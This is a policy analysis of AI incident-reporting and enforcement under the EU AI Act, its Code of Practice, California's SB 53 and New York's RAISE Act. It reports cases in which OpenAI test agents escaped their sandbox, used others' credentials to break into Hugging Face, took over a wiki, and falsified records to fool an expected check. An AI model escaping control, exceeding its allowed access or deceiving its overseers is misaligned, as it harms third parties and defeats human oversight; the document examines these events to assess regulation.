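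| 1 | Going back through the logs, the service finds that a caller whom the system ranked low has died. It tells the vendor and the authority that day. | Article 26 |
| 3 | The vendor files an incomplete report, warns its other customers, informs the authority that it will restore the previous version, and does so. It had until day 11 to report. | Articles 20 and 73 |
| 10 | Tests show the same fault in the previous version. The authority orders an urgent recall in Austria and alerts the other countries. | Article 73; Regulation 2019/1020 |
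| 30 | The authority finds that the system breaches the Act's accuracy requirements and gives the vendor 15 working days to correct it. | Article 79 |
| 51 | The repair fails. The authority provisionally bans the system and notifies the Commission and the other countries. | Article 79 |
| About 143 | If nobody has objected, every EU country must restrict the system. | Article 79 |
| About 234 | If Spain has objected, the Commission must have decided by now. | Article 81 |

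The fire service protects its callers from day 0, but a binding EU-wide decision takes roughly five to eight months. In the meantime, the vendor has to correct the system wherever it has sold it in the EU. The Polish and Spanish fire services have received a warning and may have to suspend use. The Polish and Spanish authorities have the Austrian alert and can open their own cases. The delay is most dangerous when a vendor denies the fault and customers elsewhere believe the vendor.

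### How prevention works for the same systems

Before the Austrian fire service could buy the system, the vendor had to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. It had to identify and reduce risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give deployers usable instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements continue after the sale. For example, the vendor must take account of findings from post-market monitoring in its risk assessment.

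The vendor then had to complete a conformity assessment, which shows that a system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, Article 43 lets providers do this themselves. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards, and regulated products follow their own sector's procedure. In the fire service's case, the first independent examination of the system would probably come after somebody had died. Public authorities examine many systems closely only under the response provisions, so these provisions are more important than their place near the back of the Act suggests.

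The Act gives much less attention to preparing for a shutdown. Article 15 mentions technical backup and fail-safe plans as one possible way to make a system robust. But under the Act, a fire service that uses AI to rank emergency calls does not have to practise ranking them without it.

The Act also has few rules on restarting a system. If a repair counts as a "substantial modification", Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment before the system returns to use. For most listed uses, the provider approves its own repair. After a smaller fix, or a voluntary suspension under Article 26, the companies involved decide whether to resume.

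Article 2 excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market from the Act, except for tests in real-world conditions. For those tests, Article 60 requires the provider to report serious incidents and to suspend the test if it cannot quickly reduce the danger. The high-risk rules would not have covered OpenAI's ExploitGym run, because it was an internal laboratory exercise and automated hacking is not an Annex III use.

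### Admitting a system before its assessment is finished

Article 46 creates an emergency power to relax a preventive rule. On request, an authority may let a provider supply a particular high-risk system in the authority's country before the conformity assessment is complete. It may do this only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. During a flood, for instance, a civil protection agency might want a new system for ranking rescue calls that its developer has not finished assessing.

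The authority may grant the exemption only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. The exemption doesn't waive those requirements, but gives the provider a limited period to complete the formal assessment. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If they do, the Commission decides whether the authorisation remains valid.

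In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies can start using a high-risk system before they have authorisation and ask for it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the system's outputs. This check works better for surveillance than for life-saving uses, because discarding an output cannot undo a rescue team's decision to go to the wrong house. Regulated products instead follow any emergency exemptions in their own sector's laws.

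Other countries have 15 days to challenge an emergency authorisation that allows an unassessed system, but three months to challenge an emergency order that bans a dangerous one. The shorter deadline makes sense where the system is already in use without full checks. The longer deadline does little harm in the country that issued the order, since the ban applies there in the meantime, but it prolongs the uncertainty everywhere else.

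### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, on high-risk systems, apart from one provision on guidelines. The Act's general application date is still August 2, 2026, as FPF (2026), a think tank on privacy and technology, points out. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise warns companies not to assume a blanket postponement.

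| Provision | Formal status |
|---|---|
| Definition of a serious incident (Article 3) | Applies since February 2, 2025 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) | Postponed to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Provider's corrective action (Article 20) | Postponed to the same dates |
| Deployer's duty to suspend and inform (Article 26) | Postponed to the same dates |
| Early admission (Article 46) | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
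| Monitoring and reporting (Articles 72 and 73) | Apply since August 2, 2026 |
| Authorities' powers and the Union procedure (Articles 79, 81 and 82) | Apply since August 2, 2026 |

The reporting duty is therefore formally in force, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date, but it seems to bind few providers, if any. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the Article 6 rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed dates from all of the Act except the ban on prohibited practices, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards.

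Providers of high-risk systems probably have no enforceable duty to report serious incidents under the AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest. A stricter reading is possible because legislators did not postpone Article 73, but Article 111 covers the whole Act, and the European Union explains in the Omnibus's preamble that unchanged systems may stay on sale without additional obligations. Even after December 2027, a provider could keep selling new copies of an older, unchanged design without taking on the duty, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

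Authorities can already use Article 79 against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as failing to tell people they are talking to a machine, if the system also presents a risk. Some may not be ready to do so, since legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because national authorities were set up late. If a triage system misranks patients this winter, the duties to report and suspend it will have to come from medical-device law, general product-safety law or the hospitals' own rules.

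## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The reporting duty for high-risk systems applies to almost nobody yet, but the largest AI developers have had a separate one since August 2, 2025. It covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for models so capable that their failures could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, and protect it from attack. The provider must also report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

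Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report must contain. Those details are in a code that companies can choose to sign.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The code sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The ninth deals with serious incidents and requires signatories to send the AI Office an initial report within a period that depends on the harm.

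| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, which includes somebody stealing the model's weights or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

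The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days match those for high-risk systems. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in the high-risk rules, because the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not mention them.

The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also covers what the company has done and what it thinks the authorities should do. Updates follow every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The final report adds an analysis of root causes, including any safeguards that failed. Signatories also have to look for incidents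 by checking media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other developers a way to report problems.

A recital in the chapter states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, explains that without this principle, a company facing an ambiguous event will argue that the event falls below the reporting threshold, because filing looks like a confession. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, compares the principle to the EU's rules on personal data breaches and doubts whether it will hold in practice. The principle is weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission can still use the facts in a candid report as evidence and the Code does not guarantee a lower fine to a company that reports early.

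OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 binds all of them, whether or not they signed. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so Meta must still report serious incidents without undue delay but is not bound by the Code's five-day deadline. For companies that signed, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

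### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, can prompt the Commission to act. Under Article 90, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can open a case without one.

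Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, makes this power unusually broad. Evaluators can demand the weights, the source code, access to the servers that host the model and any access that the company's own employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what they do. If the Act applies to the model, the AI Office could therefore demand the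 access that METR lacked in July.

Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined. Oddly, the precondition for demanding risk reduction is stricter than the one for demanding a recall. The Commission can demand risk reduction only after its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it can demand a recall if it considers one necessary and appropriate. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, ending the case.

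Article 93 allows the Commission to request the steps a provider needs to take to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and on representatives in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. If a company fails to report an incident, the Commission can ask for the facts under Article 91 or begin proceedings for a fine, but it has no express power to order the missing report.

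Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. It must take the provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Before deciding, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can see the file and has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, and each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Article 93 does not require comparable steps before a recall, although the general right to be heard in EU law still applies.

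### Interim measures

None of these articles contains a power to act before hearing objections. The Commission added one in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which took effect on August 10. Most elements of an emergency power are easy to identify in that provision, but not the ones that would limit how long the power lasts.

| Element | Interim measures against a general-purpose model |
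|---|---|
| Trigger | Urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects |
| Standard of evidence | A prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act |
| Who decides | The Commission |
| Who must obey | The model's provider |
| What the authority may order | Measures that include keeping the model off the market |
| Duration | No limit in the text |
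| Review | EU courts, after the decision |
| What ends the order | Nothing specified |

The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. A company that received an interim order could argue that a power to keep its product off the market goes beyond procedural detail, and that only the EU's legislators could grant it. The list of conduct that can lead to a fine also does not mention disobeying an interim measure, so the Commission would have to rely on another ground on the list to fine a company for it.

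Another obstacle is that interim measures for general-purpose models are available only if the provider appears to have broken the law, which may be hard to show in the first days after a new kind of failure. For high-risk systems, Article 82 lets national authorities require measures even when a dangerous system complies with the Act.

Almost all of these measures also concern a model's availability to customers. During the July attack, the danger came from a test inside OpenAI, so withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would not have stopped the agents. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raises the related problem that a provider can answer an order by saying it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Pandit suggests that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as restricting internet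 access until a provider has fixed the fault. Article 5(3) is worded broadly enough to allow such an order, if the Act covers the test at all.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

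By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

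In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc (2026) cites in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the Commission has announced no evaluation, interim measure, recall or fine in response to the incidents. The companies alone have decided which models to stop and when to restart them.

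### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack, but that does not establish that the Act required it to. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act did require a report in this case but may not for future incidents of the same kind. Whether they are right depends on how far the Act covers models in testing and which harms it counts.

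Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research and testing before release for both models and systems. The exception for real-world testing does little to bring ExploitGym under the Act, because it covers planned trials outside the laboratory and OpenAI intended ExploitGym to be sealed off. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exclusion puts tests like this one outside the Act.

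The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The two provisions are compatible if the duties cover the whole life of any model that a company eventually sells, including its months in testing. But a company whose agents escape may not yet know whether it will release the model.

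On that reading, whether the Act applies depends largely on which model did the damage. The Act plausibly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. The case for covering the research prototype, which OpenAI never planned to release, is much weaker. It could be covered under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which says that a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, and that the exemption for purely internal uses does not extend to models with systemic risk. But running a prototype through a security test hardly counts as putting it into service.

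The harm is just as difficult to classify. Nobody died, and the attack did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. The agents downloaded private code, but the owners still have it, so serious harm to property is hard to argue. The remaining category is infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The agents used Hugging Face users' login credentials, and EU data-protection law protects one such right. But under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, only significant, large-scale interference would count, and neither company has described interference of that kind.

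The Code fits this incident far better. OpenAI is a signatory, and its agents plainly caused a serious cybersecurity breach when they gained administrator-level access to another company's infrastructure. On July 20, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so its initial report was due by July 25. The deadline was counted from that discovery rather than from the start of the attack nine days earlier, so a developer with poor monitoring gets a later deadline.

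Yet a voluntary code cannot add a new harm to the Act's definition. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have departed from the code it relies on to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission would still have had to prove a breach of Article 55 itself. A fine would also be harder to impose because the attack took place three weeks before the power to impose fines began. OpenAI could object to a penalty for conduct in July, but not for failings that continued into August.

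OpenAI also sent the Commission a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis argues that this report was not required under the definition of a serious incident, because there was no death, no disrupted infrastructure, no apparent breach of rights and nothing close to serious harm to property. The Commission has not revealed when the report arrived or which provision OpenAI filed it under. The same reasoning would apply to the Hugging Face incident, but less strongly, because the agents there broke into a working company's servers and used other people's credentials.

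The Commission appears to think that incidents during testing can be reportable. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about what the AI Office can do before a company releases a model.

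On balance, OpenAI was required to submit the report under the Code, but only arguably under the Act. Bastians and Herbosch's warning about future incidents is therefore better supported than their claim about this one. If the prototype had attacked alone, the testing exclusion would probably have applied. If the agents had belonged to a company that never signed the Code, there would have been no five-day rule, a situation similar to the incident that Meta confirmed in August. LawAI's proposal to interpret the duty in light of its purpose would help the AI Office ask for reports, but a court may want clearer wording before it upholds a fine.

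### The Code's rules on prevention

Most of the Code's safety and security chapter covers what a developer does before anything goes wrong. A signatory must write a safety and security framework, then identify and analyse the risks of each model, including help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It decides whether those risks are acceptable, puts safeguards in place and submits a report on the model to the AI Office before release, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The security measures that ALLAI lists include preventing unauthorised access to the company's network and protecting unreleased weights. These mainly guard against theft of the model, whereas the July attack required safeguards to protect other companies from it.

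Some of these commitments also apply after an incident. Hennis points out that several of the Code's measures refer to near misses, which the Act never mentions. If near misses or serious incidents suggest that risks are no longer acceptable, the company has to reassess its framework. Such events can also require the company to update its report on the model. The agents' use of the package service, which OpenAI's responders saw on June 27, is the sort of event these measures are for. The AI Office might have learned of it through an updated model report, which is slower than an incident report but doesn't depend on anyone having been harmed.

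The Code also has something close to a rule on stopping and restarting. Under its fourth commitment, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and assess the risks again before it proceeds. If the Code covered OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the company should have made that judgement before it restarted them on July 7. But the Code leaves the decision to the company and does not require the AI Office's consent.

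The Commission may be able to use a prevention provision to punish what happened in July. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not need to show that the attack met the definition of a serious incident, but it would still have to overcome the testing exclusion.

The Code generally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless the model is similar to ones already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After an incident, the company analyses the root causes itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation. The AI Office can examine the model under Article 92 but does not have to, and by early December it had not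 announced that it would.

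## Reporting laws in California and New York

California's reporting law for frontier models took effect on January 1, 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules. It covers unreleased models, so OpenAI could not have relied on a general exclusion for testing like the one in the EU AI Act. State officials still concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the law's definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or damage on a huge scale. New York uses the same definition in a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

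### Who must report in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a year after he vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's.

Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. Both must report critical safety incidents, but the act provides penalties only for large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under the act for failing to report.

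### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Somebody accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury |
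| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

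These definitions leave out most ordinary failures. If the hospital triage system described earlier ranked a septic patient too low and the patient died, the death would probably not be reportable in California. Nobody would have stolen the model's weights or lost control of it in the usual sense, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, count a death as a serious incident whatever the type of malfunction.

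Developers ordinarily have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, which limits its value as an early warning. Compromised weights and loss of control qualify only if someone has died or been injured, and catastrophic harm qualifies only once it has begun. Deception is the only category that can trigger an urgent warning before any harm has occurred.

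### What the state does with a report

In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file them. A report needs only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

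The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not give the office power to order a developer to act on an incident.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The first summary should show whether developers filed any reports in the law's first year.

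Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries could alert the state to a danger before it becomes an incident, but developers assess the risk themselves. SB 53 also does not define internal use, so a company could argue that a sealed security test does not count.

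SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

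An engineer who happens to notice agents leaving each other messages may not have a job that qualifies for this protection, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. The whistleblower chapter has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes property damage from compromised weights. That definition affects which employees qualify but doesn't change what companies must report.

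The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that just passes the revenue threshold. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is at least 3 per cent.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The spokesperson's statement explains the law's purpose but not which words excluded this incident.

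Compromised weights are easy to rule out because neither company has reported that agents took or changed a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face did lose private code and login credentials.

The incident falls short of catastrophic harm only in scale. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three listed kinds of conduct. But nothing that either company has disclosed comes close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The more natural reading is that the catastrophe itself has to happen, though a lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk can "materialise" in part and cause a smaller harm.

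Loss of control is reportable only if it meets the condition "causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had lost control of its agents by any ordinary meaning of the phrase, and would have had to report it without that condition. The condition would also exclude an agent that shut down a company's servers for a week, if nobody was injured.

Deception is the hardest category to dismiss because it does not require harm to have occurred. The law excludes deception only within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. ExploitGym tested whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation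 OpenAI was running.

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research found deception. Some agents falsified their own records, and the attack was mainly an attempt to fool a check they expected OpenAI to run. The state could still answer that the falsifications were small, that the check did not exist, and that one limited intrusion does not demonstrate a "materially increased" risk of mass casualties. SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase, so neither side could easily prove its case.

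Snow's conclusion therefore holds for three of the categories but is open to challenge on deception. He also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. SB 53 allows a developer to amend a report when new facts emerge, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no way to demand a first report or obtain the evidence.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that more work was needed. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act, and that critics who had called the risks science fiction were wrong. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now want SB 53 strengthened. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and legislators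 from New York and Illinois also asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

OpenAI could owe a penalty under SB 53 if its handling of the warnings in June and July departed from its published safety framework, even though it did not have to report the incident. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which must cover how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

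### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has almost the same definitions as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) sets the same computing and revenue thresholds and lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The two laws differ in timing and administration.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
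| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
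| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer specifies | Every three months, or as the office agrees |
| First anonymised annual report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Registration | None | Large developers must register |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

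The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the reporting period when a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Had the attack been reportable, the company would have had until July 23 under New York's rule and August 4 under California's. The EU's Code of Practice gave it until July 25. But New York defines a reportable incident as California does, so Snow's reasoning would exclude the attack there too. New York's shorter deadline applies only to the few incidents that the law requires companies to report.

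The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). By January 1, large developers must file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and three people officials can contact. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change, and they share the office's running costs.

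Registration is the closest thing to a licence in either law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. But a company stays registered by submitting accurate paperwork and paying its share, no matter how dangerous its model is. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, after notice and a hearing, but nothing in the section lets it cancel a registration because of an incident.

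New York's reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, even after the office passes them to another agency. Both states can let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting standard. In that case, developers must still send New York a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities, whereas California's SB 53 has no such requirement.

The New York office may also write new rules. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. The office could ask for an analysis of causes, and perhaps for reports of near misses. By contrast, California's Office of Emergency Services can make regulations under SB 53 only to recognise federal standards.

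It is uncertain whether DIGIT can do much in its first year. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general handles enforcement and announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

### What New York dropped from the 2025 bill

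New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and negotiated an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the entire 2025 text.

According to Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, the 2025 text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment contains no such prohibition, but a developer must now describe how it assesses catastrophic risk when deciding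 whether to deploy a model.

The amendment also narrowed what companies must report. The 2025 text covered "safety incidents", which included events that had not yet caused critical harm. An earlier print of the bill, also on the New York State Senate's website, listed four kinds of event that counted if they provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls. Both happened in the July attack by OpenAI's agents, so a definition like this would probably have covered it.

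The maximum penalty also fell, and now starts at $1 million instead of $10 million. The earlier version would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Together with the ban on unreasonably risky models, this could have given New York a way to stop a release. The amended act provides only for financial penalties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

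Some of this may return. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes an unenacted proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors, more scrutiny of how companies develop models, and possible limits on their computing resources.

### Published frameworks and no power to suspend

Both acts require preventive measures as well as incident reports. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards it will apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how it will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

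California and New York require developers' frameworks to cover the same subjects, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' framework requirements identical, but New York's wording gives the attorney general a somewhat better basis for rejecting a vague document.

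Neither act lets an agency suspend, restrict or recall a model, and neither contains interim measures like those available to the European Commission. A developer does not need permission to resume after an incident. Police or a public safety agency receiving a 24-hour warning might have powers under other laws.

If a company's framework says it will pause a model after a serious failure, failing to do so would violate the act. But the company writes its own framework, and it can later remove the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. The act gives companies another reason to make fewer promises, because it penalises breaking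 them but doesn't require any particular one.

### The case for and against reporting first

The main argument for these laws is that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. Reports would show them which failures occur before they decide what to prohibit. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for safety and accountability. Newsom had asked a group of experts for recommendations after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 implements many of them.

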